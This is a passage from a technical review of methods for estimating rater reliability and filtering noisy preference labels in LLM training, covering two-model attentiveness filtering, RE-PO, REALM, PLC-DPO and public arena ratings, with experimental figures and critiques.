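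| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | Beta | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer3 | Beta | 67% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 52% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | Beta | 51% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 58% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | Beta | 56% | 60% |

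Filtering helped in all eight comparisons, by about four points on average. The Qwen results came from a very unequal pair of models, with a μ of 0.98. The average gain was the same for the Llama results, where the pair had a μ of 0.75 to 0.80, so the method doesn't seem to need an extreme gap between the two models.

However, Skywork was also the judge in these comparisons. The filter recovered the labels that agreed with Skywork, and the model trained on those labels then did better under Skywork's judgments. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm can remove random labels, but not of whether people would like the resulting model. Some independent evidence comes from two ordinary benchmarks, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Filtering raised scores in six of the eight comparisons on each benchmark, and the largest change was three points.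 The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, and chance alone could move a score on such a sample by two or three points.

A second experiment varied the gap between the two models, using the beta population. It included an "oracle" that filtered users by their true attentiveness.

| Models | μ | Unfiltered | Filtered | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
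| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last row is a control in which the two models are equal. Votes then carry no information about attentiveness, so the filter dropped a fifth of users more or less at random, and the win rate stayed at 59%. The gains in the other rows therefore don't come simply from training on less data. The oracle still reached 67%, which shows that there were attentive users to identify.

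Cai and Li conclude that a moderate gap is best, because the model learns little from a very weak answer B. Their win rates don't show this, since the filter reached 64% with both unequal pairs.

### Would the developer do as well without the users?

When μ is 0.98, the developer already knows nearly all the right labels. In the two-type population, 17.6% of unfiltered labels are coin flips, so about 91% of labels agree with Skywork. Perfect filtering would raise that to 99%, but the developer could reach 98% without any user labels by always labelling answer A the winner.

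Cai and Li don't test this baseline, but there is evidence that it works. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) built preference pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. These labels matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, the score rose to 62.9. Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so the result might be different for a developer who wants to learn what users like.

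Geng and colleagues also trained on 21 pairings of models from one family. The benefit grew with the quality gap and then levelled off, so these results also give little reason to worry that a very large gap does harm.

Users improve on the developer's guess that the stronger model's answer is better only when they correctly prefer the weaker model's answer. With a μ of 0.98, that happens on 2% of pairs. With a μ of 0.74, it happens on 26%, and users' labels are then much more useful than the developer's guess. But the filter treats every vote for the weaker model as evidence of carelessness. A wider gap between the models therefore makes users easier to judge but leaves less to learn from them.

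### How many users to keep

A strict filter leaves cleaner data but less of it. Cai and Li trained models on different shares of users and found that the best share depended on how attentive the population was. When most users were fairly attentive (the beta distribution with an average η of 0.75), keeping 80% of users worked best. When the average was 0.5, a stricter filter did better.

A rough calculation suggests that the developer should keep nearly everyone. Suppose training averages the votes of N users whose average attentiveness is m. The signal grows as N·m and the random noise as √N. Adding one more user improves the ratio of signal to noise only if that user's η is more than about m/2, because a less attentive user adds more noise than signal. For the population with an average of 0.75, the cut-off is about 0.375, and only about 1% of users fall below it.

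Dropping 20% worked best in the simulations, probably because data were not scarce. In the experiment with equal models, losing a random fifth of users did no harm. Random answers also shrink the learned score differences, and more data can't undo that. A developer can therefore use a strict filter when feedback is plentiful but should use a lenient one when it is scarce.

Cai and Li could find the best share because they had Skywork's rating of every answer. They also kept exactly 80% of users, matching the proportion who were attentive. A real developer could estimate that proportion with EM, but any error in μ would affect the estimate.

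### When μ is unknown or differs between users

Votes alone can't separate one person's η from their μ, as the earlier example of indistinguishable users showed. But if everyone shares the same μ, not knowing it makes little difference. Cai and Li simulated finding the more attentive half of users, once with the true μ and once with only a prior centred on 0.8, and accuracy was about the same. Accuracy depended much more on the value of μ, improving steadily as μ rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

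A shared μ doesn't change how users rank, so if they have all cast the same number of votes, a developer who keeps a fixed share of them can count each user's votes for A instead of running EM. EM is useful when users cast different numbers of votes or when the developer wants an absolute threshold.

Cai and Li also prove that EM can learn a shared μ from the votes if attentiveness, η, follows a beta distribution and the data are unlimited. This works because a wrong μ would distort the distribution of η into a shape that no beta distribution has, so it depends on the beta assumption being right. It fails for a population with two types of user, because a wrong μ would only replace the two values of η with two others, and the population would still appear to have two types.

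Differences in μ between users are harder to handle. Cai and Li estimated μ for several pairs of models on three sets of prompts and found that it varied by no more than 0.05 in either direction. Because each set mixes many people's questions, this suggests that the average μ is fairly stable, but individual users could still differ widely.

They offer three replies. The first is to group users by topic, such as doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and give each group its own μ. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two groups, EM recovered μ values of 0.6 and 0.9, starting from 0.51 for both. EM was given each user's group, and each user had cast 60 to 100 votes.

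Another option is to estimate a user's μ by having a reward model score both answers to each of the user's prompts and averaging its predictions. Cai and Li argue that the reward model's errors on single pairs are too large for it to do the labelling itself, but tend to cancel in an average. This holds for random errors, but if the reward model consistently misjudges what a particular user wants, the average will be wrong too.

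The third reply is to give each user a separate prior on μ, narrow for familiar topics and wide for unfamiliar ones. Their example of a wide prior spreads μ evenly from 0.5 to 1. Under that prior, the user with 33 votes out of 50 could have any η from 0.32 to 1. This range reflects the uncertainty accurately but is too wide to be much use for filtering users. Even this prior excludes people for whom the weaker model is usually better.

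### Careful people who look careless

The filter could misjudge Nadia, the doctor who prefers blunt answers. Suppose that bluntness decides 30% of her choices, and that the weaker model writes the blunter answer in 80% of those cases. In her other choices, she picks A 74% of the time, like any attentive user. Overall, she will pick A about 58% of the time, or 29 times in 50. A developer who assumes a μ of 0.74 would estimate her η at 0.33 instead of 1. In the population with two types, the developer would give her only a 21% chance of being attentive.

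Such users may be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) found that most disagreements between annotators had causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style, not simple noise. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's choices better when it gave each annotator separate weights on subjective features. Some of these preferences should still be kept out of general training. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The study used an AI model to screen out such requests one at a time, which removes less feedback than discarding everything the user has said.

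An earlier paper that shares an author with Cai and Li describes a check that Nadia would pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, used the same attentiveness model for hired annotators. They calculated that comparing an annotator's labels with the true preference probabilities would take 100 to 500 labels per person on three of four datasets, because most pairs were close calls. Their alternative was to show an annotator the same pair twice. If δ measures how inconsistent even a careful person is, then:

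P(same choice both times) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This formula doesn't contain μ, so unusual tastes don't count against a user. With a δ of 0.1, about nine repeated pairs would distinguish an η of 0.2 from one of 0.98, under the same error limits that required 41 votes at a μ of 0.74. A platform can't require end users to repeat a comparison, but it could occasionally ask them to.

Attention also varies within one person. Cai and Li expect users to read long answers less carefully, and suggest letting η depend on the prompt and the answers, so that the developer can drop individual votes instead of whole users. Users' behaviour on the page might help identify which votes to drop. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people's gaze and mouse movements as they compared answers, and found that these data improved the training of most of the models it tested. The study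 also notes that long answers are hard to judge because different people like different parts of them.

The model can't represent deliberate lying either, because η is never negative. Someone who always picks the worse answer gets an η of 0 and the filter removes them, but a liar who usually votes for A would pass the filter.

### What the design asks of a platform

The theory requires long histories, which Cai and Li expect heavy chatbot use to supply. But few users rate fifty answers, and the filtering rule works poorly with short records. In the same two-type population with a μ of 0.74, nobody with five or fewer votes can reach 95%, even by picking A every time. With six votes, a user passes only by picking A all six times, which 16% of attentive users and 3% of casual ones would do, so the rule discards five-sixths of the attentive users. Every label it keeps also favors the stronger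 model, so the developer could have written the same labels without asking anyone.

The platform also has to show users answers that it knows are worse on average. Users see the better answer too, but they spend time reading a poor one, and a half-billion-parameter model writes many poor ones. Companies that already compare a new version with an old one could collect suitable votes without asking anything more of users. However, successive versions are often close in quality, so the developer needs far more votes from each person.

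The side on which the stronger model's answer appears must also be random. Otherwise, a user who always clicks on the left could look either very attentive or hostile. Even with random sides, a user who picks the longer answer without reading will seem attentive if the stronger model tends to write more.

No published study appears to have tried the two-model design on real users. Later work on rater reliability, such as the method of Huang and colleagues, has gone back to having several annotators judge each pair. A platform could run a first trial without training a model. It could run the comparisons for a few weeks, have experts judge a sample of the same pairs, and check whether the users with high estimated attentiveness agree with the experts more often.

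## Using the model in training as the second judge

When only one user has judged an answer, a developer can still compare that user's label with a model's prediction. A reward model, or the chatbot itself under DPO, assigns a probability to every label. If the model predicts one user's labels well and another's no better than chance, the first user is probably more reliable. The developer can then give the first user's labels more weight, retrain the model and compare again. This works on ordinary feedback, without the deliberately weaker answers in Cai and Li's design. But the model used to estimate the users' reliability is itself trained on their labels.

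### Learning from one label per item

Expectation maximization (EM), the usual way of fitting the Dawid–Skene model, fails completely when each item has only one label. EM starts from the majority vote, which is then just that one label, so every rater always agrees with the majority and EM rates them all as perfect. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) avoids this by comparing raters with a classifier's predictions instead of the majority vote.

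The Model Bootstrapped EM algorithm first trains an image classifier on the workers' raw labels. It then treats the classifier's predictions as the truth and counts how often each worker matches them, which gives a table of that worker's error rates. It uses these tables to compute the probability of each possible true label for each image, then retrains the classifier on those probabilities. Two rounds were enough in the experiments.

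The method works because a classifier learns patterns that hold across many images, and random labels have no such pattern. Suppose careful workers label images correctly and random workers pick one of ten classes at random. If the classifier is right on 80% of images, a careful worker will match it about 80% of the time and a random worker about 10%. But a classifier that memorised every label would match every worker, and EM would again rate them all as perfect.

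Preference pairs have only two labels, so careful and careless users are harder to tell apart. The agreement formula from the crowdsourcing section still applies, with the model as the second rater. If the model is right 80% of the time, a user who is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 74% of pairs, and a user who guesses agrees on 50%. About 25 labels would separate these two users under the same error limits as in the earlier table of votes. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the agreement rates are 58% and 50%, and separating the users takes about 240 labels.

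The formula also shows that comparing a user with the model tells the developer only the product of their two edges over chance, as with two human raters. This is because the model rates the same items as every user, but the users still don't rate the same items as one another. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm in effect assumes a perfect model, so it counts the model's mistakes against the users. It still ranks users correctly only if the model is about equally accurate on every user's items.

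Khetan and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the classifier gets close to the best one of its type and the estimated error rates can be wrong by only a limited amount. The proof assumes two equally common classes, random assignment of workers to items, and fresh data at each step. For m workers and a failure probability of δ, the guarantee requires at least 4,096·m·ln(64m/δ) labels in total. With 1,000 workers and a δ of 5%, that is about 58,000 labels per worker.

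Proofs like this usually require far more data than is needed in practice. A more important restriction is that the bound on how far off the estimated error rates can be never falls below 16 times the error rate of the best available classifier, however much data there is. If that classifier is wrong on 1% of items, the estimates could be off by 16 percentage points and still satisfy the guarantee. If the best available reward model is wrong on a quarter of pairs, the guarantee is useless for estimating its users' error rates, because the bound is at least 400 percentage points.

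In practice the algorithm needed much less. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 100 simulated workers labeled about 500 images each, and each image was labeled by only one worker. The resulting classifier was nearly as accurate as one trained with the workers' true error rates.

Khetan and colleagues also used real workers' labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which about nine people had marked the objects in each image. With all nine sets of labels, the algorithm reached an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for ordinary EM, 0.433 for majority vote and 0.512 for training on the official labels. When they fixed the total at 35,000 labels, labeling as many images as possible once each worked best. Their theory predicts this for workers who are at least 82.5% accurate, and in the experiments it was also true for much less accurate workers.

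Collecting one label per answer is therefore not wasteful in itself. But a good answer about tax and a good answer about grief have much less in common than two photographs of dogs, so a model may find answer quality harder to learn from single labels than a classifier finds the appearance of a dog from thousands of photographs.

### How RE-PO weighs each label

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs. The method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, gives every label a latent variable z, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. A label is correct if it matches the preference that annotators would have reported without errors. User j's reliability, pⱼ, is the probability that one of that user's labels is correct.

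Let m be the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer the user chose really is the better one. Under DPO, this comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance of seeing the user's label is then:

P(label) = p·m + (1 − p)(1 − m)

Either the user chose the better answer, or the other answer was better and the user made an error. If we write p as (1 + η)/2, the formula becomes η·m + (1 − η)/2, which is the attentiveness formula. Cai and Li had to assume an average μ for each user, whereas RE-PO computes m separately for every pair. If m is accurate, RE-PO can therefore allow for a user whose prompts mostly produce answers of similar quality.

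In the expectation step, RE-PO calculates w, the probability that a label is correct given both the user's reliability and the model's prediction:

w = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

Suppose a user's reliability is 0.7. If the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.8, then w is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. If the model gives it 0.2, then w is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. This calculation is the weighted vote from the crowdsourcing section with two voters, the user and the model.

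The maximization step has two parts. RE-PO trains the model on both possible labels, in proportion to their probabilities:

loss = −[w·ln(m) + (1 − w)·ln(1 − m)]

It then sets each user's reliability to the average w of that user's labels:

pⱼ = (sum of w over user j's labels) / (number of user j's labels)

RE-PO's loss moves m towards w with a force proportional to w − m, whereas ordinary DPO moves m towards 1 with a force proportional to 1 − m. For the label with an m of 0.8, RE-PO reduces the force from 0.2 to 0.1. For the label with an m of 0.2, which contradicts the model, RE-PO reduces it from 0.8 to 0.17, so the label has about a fifth of the influence it would have under ordinary DPO.

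Cao and colleagues describe a very low w as reversing the direction of training. With DPO, however, w is greater than m whenever the user's reliability, p, is above 0.5, so the user's label still moves the model towards the answer they chose, though the effect may be almost zero. RE-PO trains against a label only when p has fallen below 0.5.

Recomputing every w after each change to the model would be slow, so the practical version keeps a running estimate. After each batch of training data, it updates the users who appear in that batch:

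pⱼ ← (1 − α)·pⱼ + α·(average w of user j's labels in the batch)

Cao and colleagues set α to 0.1 and start every user's reliability at 0.9. If a user's labels in one batch have an average w of 0.6, their reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.87. For users with few ratings, the starting value works rather like a shared prior. After one pass through the data, it still makes up at least 59% of the estimate for someone with five ratings.

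### What the RE-PO experiments tested

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related training methods, IPO, SimPO and CPO. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and had an AI judge compare their answers with reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2 test. The table gives win rates adjusted for length. It includes label smoothing, a simpler method that assigns every label the same small probability of being wrong.

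| Model | Method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B | CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

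RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight rows, by 3.4 points on average, while label smoothing made almost no difference on average. (The paper's text gives the standard IPO score for Llama as 48.6%, but only the table's 43.6% fits the gain it reports.)

The training data didn't record who had labelled each pair, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator with a single reliability. These results therefore don't show whether the method can tell good raters from bad ones. The gains must come from using the model to pick out doubtful labels.

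Some of the labels RE-PO picked out were clearly bad. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. The preferred answer gave the right number and then a long series of invented exercises, while the rejected answer gave the same number and one line of explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

A second experiment estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 people who annotated MultiPref, the dataset that Huang and colleagues later used. RE-PO raised Llama's adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar in size with a different AI judge.

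This is the best evidence so far for RE-PO with real raters, but it has two gaps. Cao and colleagues didn't compare estimating a separate reliability for each rater with estimating one shared reliability on this dataset. Since a shared reliability had produced similar gains on the other data, the improvement may have little to do with knowing who was reliable. MultiPref also has four judgements for every pair, so the model could learn from other raters' judgements of the same pair it was helping to judge. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, kept one random judgement per pair from MultiPref to imitate ordinary data collection. Running RE-PO on that version would be a fairer test for chatbot feedback.

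The estimated reliabilities are also hard to check. RE-PO placed most annotators near 1, with a tail of much lower scores. Huang and colleagues' version of Dawid–Skene placed most of the same people between 0.5 and 0.8. The scales differ because Huang and colleagues counted ties as a third label, but a developer who used the scores as weights would treat the annotators very differently depending on the method.

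The results also depended on the starting reliability. With DPO on Mistral, starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% in the table, but starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave only about 31%, which loses more than half of the gain over standard DPO's 28.5%. The main experiments used the best setting, which was identified using the same test as the main results.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) retested RE-PO in *PLC-DPO* and got much weaker results. Over 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, models trained with RE-PO beat models trained with plain DPO 49.2% of the time. When they reversed 30% of the labels, RE-PO beat DPO trained on the same data 55.1% of the time on one dataset and 49.8% on another.

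Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which won 60.5% of the time, and they used one fixed recipe throughout. RE-PO depends heavily on its settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But a developer can't count on the gains reported in the original paper.

### REALM and real crowd labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a similar model for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as classifying a comment as toxic. With K possible labels and an expertise e between 0 and 1, the chance that an annotator gives label y is:

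P(label y) = e·P(y according to the model) + (1 − e)/K

With two labels, this is the same as the attentiveness formula, so REALM and RE-PO describe the same behaviour in any user who does better than chance. REALM can't represent a user who does worse than chance, because e can't be negative. It adjusts the language model and all the expertise values together rather than alternating EM steps, and uses a faster learning rate for the expertise values.

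In the simulations, three annotators labelled multiple-choice questions, with one label per question. The annotators had different accuracies, such as 90%, 10% and 10%, and the researchers varied the kinds of mistakes the annotators made. REALM beat ordinary training on the noisy labels in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The gains were larger when most annotators were bad. For the medium-sized model, the average gain was 10.5 points with one good annotator out of three and 2.2 points with two.

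Expertise differs from accuracy here, although Ghiasvand and colleagues treat them as the same. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so an annotator who is right half the time has an expertise of 0.33. REALM estimated 0.33 on one four-option dataset, which the paper presents as a less sharp estimate of 0.5.

The estimates were much worse with two options, the case that matters for preference pairs. A 90% accurate annotator should have an expertise of 0.8, but REALM estimated between 0.28 and 0.44. The trained model's accuracy also depended on the learning rate for expertise. In the simulation with one good annotator, the medium-sized model scored 41.9% at a rate of 0.1 and 65.7% at a rate of 0.5, on questions where guessing scores 50%.

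The mirror-image problem probably explains this. Two of the three annotators were right only 10% of the time, which with two options means they almost always picked the wrong answer rather than guessing. A model that reversed every answer and rated those two as reliable would therefore fit the labels better than the truth does. REALM presumably avoided this solution at the higher rate because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly, and the expertise values moved before the bad labels had overwritten that ability. A model starts with no comparable knowledge of what users happen to like.

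REALM also reports results with real crowdworkers, which are rare for singly labelled data. The table compares REALM with ordinary training when each text had a label from only one person.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Ordinary training | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 2 | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 3 | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 84.2% | 87.0% |
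| Emotions in Reddit comments | 7 | 62.1% | 62.5% |

These figures are for the medium-sized model. With a larger one, the gains on the first three datasets were between 3 and 4 points. The emotion dataset was a control with trained annotators of similar quality, so REALM had little room to improve results there, and it did not make them worse.

The real labels therefore support the idea, including on two-label tasks. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool only from the annotators who agreed most and least with the official labels, so ordinary users would presumably be harder to separate. Each of the four tasks also uses the same few labels for every text, so the model can learn what an insult looks like from one set of comments and recognise it in another.

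A multi-task version of REALM gives each annotator a separate expertise for each task, which would suit Nadia, whose skill differs between medicine and code. In a simulation with three annotators, each reliable on one of three tasks, this version raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%. The developer would first have to sort the prompts by subject, and would need enough ratings from Nadia in each.

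### When the model is confidently wrong

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated RE-PO updates converge to a user's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. They do this by showing that the likelihood, as a function of reliability, has a single peak at the true value. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the true preferences. The model's probabilities also can't all be 0.5, because they would then give no information about the user.

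Perfect calibration is a strong assumption, because a developer who had a perfectly calibrated model would already know most of what they were collecting feedback to learn.

Suppose Nadia rates answers about a drug whose recommended dose has changed. She picks the correct answer every time, but the model is 90% confident in the old dose, so m is 0.1 for each of her labels. Her reliability starts at 0.7. If the model stays fixed, two full updates give:

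0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

0.21 × 0.1 / (0.21 × 0.1 + 0.79 × 0.9) = 0.03

Each update divides her estimated odds of being right by nine. The running update lowers her estimated reliability more slowly, from 0.7 to 0.65 and then 0.60, but it still falls below 0.5 after five batches. From then on, RE-PO trains against her labels, so every correct choice she makes pushes the model further towards the wrong dose.

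Few users contradict the model every time, but milder versions of the problem are probably common. Suppose a user is always right, and the model is always 90% confident but is right on only a share f of that user's pairs. RE-PO's estimate of the user's reliability then settles at (f − 0.1)/0.8. If the model is right on 90% of the pairs, the estimate is 1, as it should be. At 70% it is 0.75, and at 50% it is 0.5, the same as for someone who flips a coin. Experts who ask the model its hardest questions would therefore get some of the lowest scores.

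The error comes from the model's overconfidence rather than its lack of knowledge. If the model were right on 60% of the pairs and gave its choices a probability of 60%, the estimate would be 1 again. A developer using this method should check calibration separately for each subject, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about drug doses.

The model changes during real training. Under DPO, scores measure change from the original copy, so m is 0.5 for every pair at the start. Each w then equals the user's starting reliability, and Nadia's labels count as much as anyone's. If few other people ask about the drug, the model may learn the new dose from her. If most users who rate such answers prefer the old dose, the model will probably learn the old dose from them, and her estimated reliability will fall.

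Comparing a user with the model is much like comparing that user with everyone who rated similar answers, because the model learned from their ratings. It also learns any mistakes those people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn any consistent shift in its raters' judgements. If such a shift raises the share who prefer one answer from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly will score that answer 0.12 higher than the other.

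Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned. They say that they start from strong models that already have good preferences, and that they saw no such failure across a wide range of settings. But under DPO those preferences don't enter m at the start and can only influence how the model generalises from the labels.

SimPO and CPO use the model's own probabilities for the answers, so its prior knowledge affects training from the beginning, but that knowledge may not help much. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested several open models that had already been through preference training. On common datasets, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one less than 60% of the time. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the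 starting model ranks incorrectly.

Cao and colleagues' other evidence comes from simulated noise. They took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and trained a small model on copies of a dataset with different amounts of added noise. RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, both with one simulated annotator and with two. In the test with two, both annotators labelled the same pairs, and one had no added noise while the other was given steadily more. The added errors followed no common pattern that a model could learn. The experiment shows that RE-PO can measure carelessness, but it doesn't test how RE-PO rates someone who is right when most others are wrong.

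### Choosing a better judge

The simplest precaution is to wait before trusting the model. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, also uses the model in training to judge labels, but doesn't take into account who gave them. It treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie. It starts with ordinary DPO and later corrects only the labels on which the model's evidence is clear. When the researchers trained a small model without either safeguard, its average win rate against plain DPO fell from 59% to 49%.

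Cho and colleagues also tested directly whether the method was merely confirming its own mistakes. After they reversed 20% of the labels, the method gave a reversed pair a higher "reversed" score than an untouched one 73% of the time. On untouched data, the same score predicted fairly well where a separate reward model would disagree with the label. This evidence is better than RE-PO's, although the reversals were again artificial. They acknowledge that the method may still go wrong when the model in training and the original copy share systematic errors.

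A developer could also prevent users' own labels from counting as evidence in their favour. Khetan and colleagues' proof assumes fresh data at each step for a similar reason. For example, the developer could divide users into two halves, train a model on each half, and use each model to judge only the other half. This removes the effect of memorising a user's labels, but not of mistakes that both halves share.

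A separate reward model helps with shared mistakes only if it learned from different evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data behind four reward models and found that superficial features the models tended to favour were also more common in the answers people had chosen. If users and the reward model both favour longer answers, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. Running the code, looking up the dose or asking an expert gives more independent evidence.

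A stronger judge, like the stronger model in Cai and Li's design, raises the question of why the developer needs the users at all. Users are still useful when they have information the judge lacks. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the user is right 69% of the time. The judge is too inaccurate to replace this user, but its agreement can show which labels are most likely to be correct, and over a few dozen ratings it can show that the user isn't guessing.

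A separate judge would also be better for privacy. RE-PO and REALM update reliabilities throughout training, so the developer has to keep each rating's user code until training ends. With a fixed judge, the developer could delete the codes before training starts.

None of this helps much with matters of taste, where a user who disagrees with the judge may just want something different. On factual questions, when a user's estimated reliability is falling towards 0.5, experts could review a sample of that user's disagreements with the model. If the experts side with the user, the developer has found a mistake in the model and may also have found one of the users it most needs to keep.

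## Evidence from public rating platforms: model arenas and Community Notes

On some public websites, many people rate the same thing, which doesn't happen in private chats. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors compare AI models. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, volunteers rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. Neither site pays its raters or tests their competence, so they resemble end users more than annotators do. Both sites have published large sets of ratings.

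### Different prompts, recurring models

A visitor to an arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. As with chatbots, two visitors rarely see the same pair of answers, but many visitors compare the same models. Twenty models form only 190 pairs, so 33,000 votes average about 174 per pair. Scoring models instead of individual answers therefore restores the overlap between raters that crowdsourcing methods need.

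Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, uses this kind of overlap to estimate the items' scores and the raters' reliability together. Its formula, which RE-PO later applied to single answers, combines a voter's reliability with the chance that one answer is better. RE-PO takes that chance from the model in training, while Crowd-BT calculates it from one score per AI model. Each score depends on hundreds or thousands of votes, so one voter's choices barely affect the scores used to estimate that voter's reliability.

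In am-ELO, Liu and colleagues instead give each voter an ability θ, which multiplies the difference between the two models' scores. This is the same parameter as the sensitivity β from earlier, so am-ELO suits people who struggle with close calls. Crowd-BT suits people who click carelessly, because its formula is equivalent to the attentiveness formula.

When am-ELO fits the scores, each vote moves them by the voter's θ times the difference between the actual and predicted result. Votes from someone with a θ of zero have no effect, and votes from someone with a negative θ count in reverse.

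### What 42 voters can show

Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 votes that Chatbot Arena had collected from 13,000 IP addresses in 2023. They dropped every address with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 addresses (0.3%) and 4,321 votes (13%). The other addresses averaged about two votes each. Very few people left enough of a record for this method, even on a site that exists for voting. An IP address also doesn't reliably identify one person, since an office may share one and a traveller may use several.

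With these 42 voters, am-ELO predicted votes slightly better than the usual methods. It had an AUC (the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen win as more likely than a randomly chosen loss) of 0.758, compared with 0.749 for traditional Elo ratings, which update the scores one vote at a time. Fitting all the votes at once without estimating voters' abilities gave 0.750, so nearly all of the gain came from estimating abilities. The gain is only slightly larger than the reported margin of about 0.007 on each figure, so this is weak evidence, though it comes from real people's votes.

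In the other tests, Liu and colleagues artificially altered the votes of up to half of the voters by turning every result into a tie, reversing every win, replacing each win at random with a tie or a loss, or mixing these methods. The F1 score for identifying the altered voters was about 90% when am-ELO flagged voters with abilities below zero, and up to 95% with a slightly higher cut-off.

None of these changes simulates ordinary carelessness. Someone who clicks at random still picks the better model about half the time, but the "random" alteration changed every winning vote. The altered voters therefore disagreed with everyone else more often than random clickers would, which made them easier to detect.

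The method also requires all abilities to add up to 1. Without this constraint, three of five runs ranked the models in the opposite order from the other two, because of the reversal ambiguity described earlier. The constraint removes the ambiguity by assuming that voters are reliable on balance.

A high θ shows only that a person's votes fit the overall ranking. Suppose one model is the best at medicine but ranks low overall. Nadia asks only medical questions and correctly keeps voting for that model, so her θ falls. If her θ drops below zero, am-ELO will treat each of these votes as support for the model she voted against. The formula has no term for the prompt, so it can't distinguish a specialist from someone who deliberately votes for worse answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms exclude voters with low θ and reward those with high θ, which would give people a reason to vote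 for whichever model they think is popular.

### How honest votes can mislead

Arena rankings affect publicity and revenue, so developers have an incentive to cheat. Three groups of researchers have simulated extra votes on copies of real voting records to measure how easy cheating would be.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated a voter who always favours one model. Raising the fifth-ranked model to fourth place took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. The model in 129th place, which had far fewer genuine votes, rose four places with 381 votes. The attacker would have had to request about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes, because the favoured model seldom appeared.

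Someone trying to raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena can also use votes on comparisons that don't include it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that a vote between two models changes their Bradley–Terry scores, and through them the scores of every model that has been compared with either one. By including these indirect votes, they improved a model's rank with hundreds of votes in a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes.

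These voters lie about which answer is better, so a reliability score might catch them. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that votes can manipulate the rankings without being dishonest. They took about 100,000 real votes on 55 models and added votes only on the kinds of prompt where a chosen model does well. Every added vote was for the answer that a real voter had preferred. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, and as few as 500 added votes could change a model's rank. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through added votes on Hungarian prompts.

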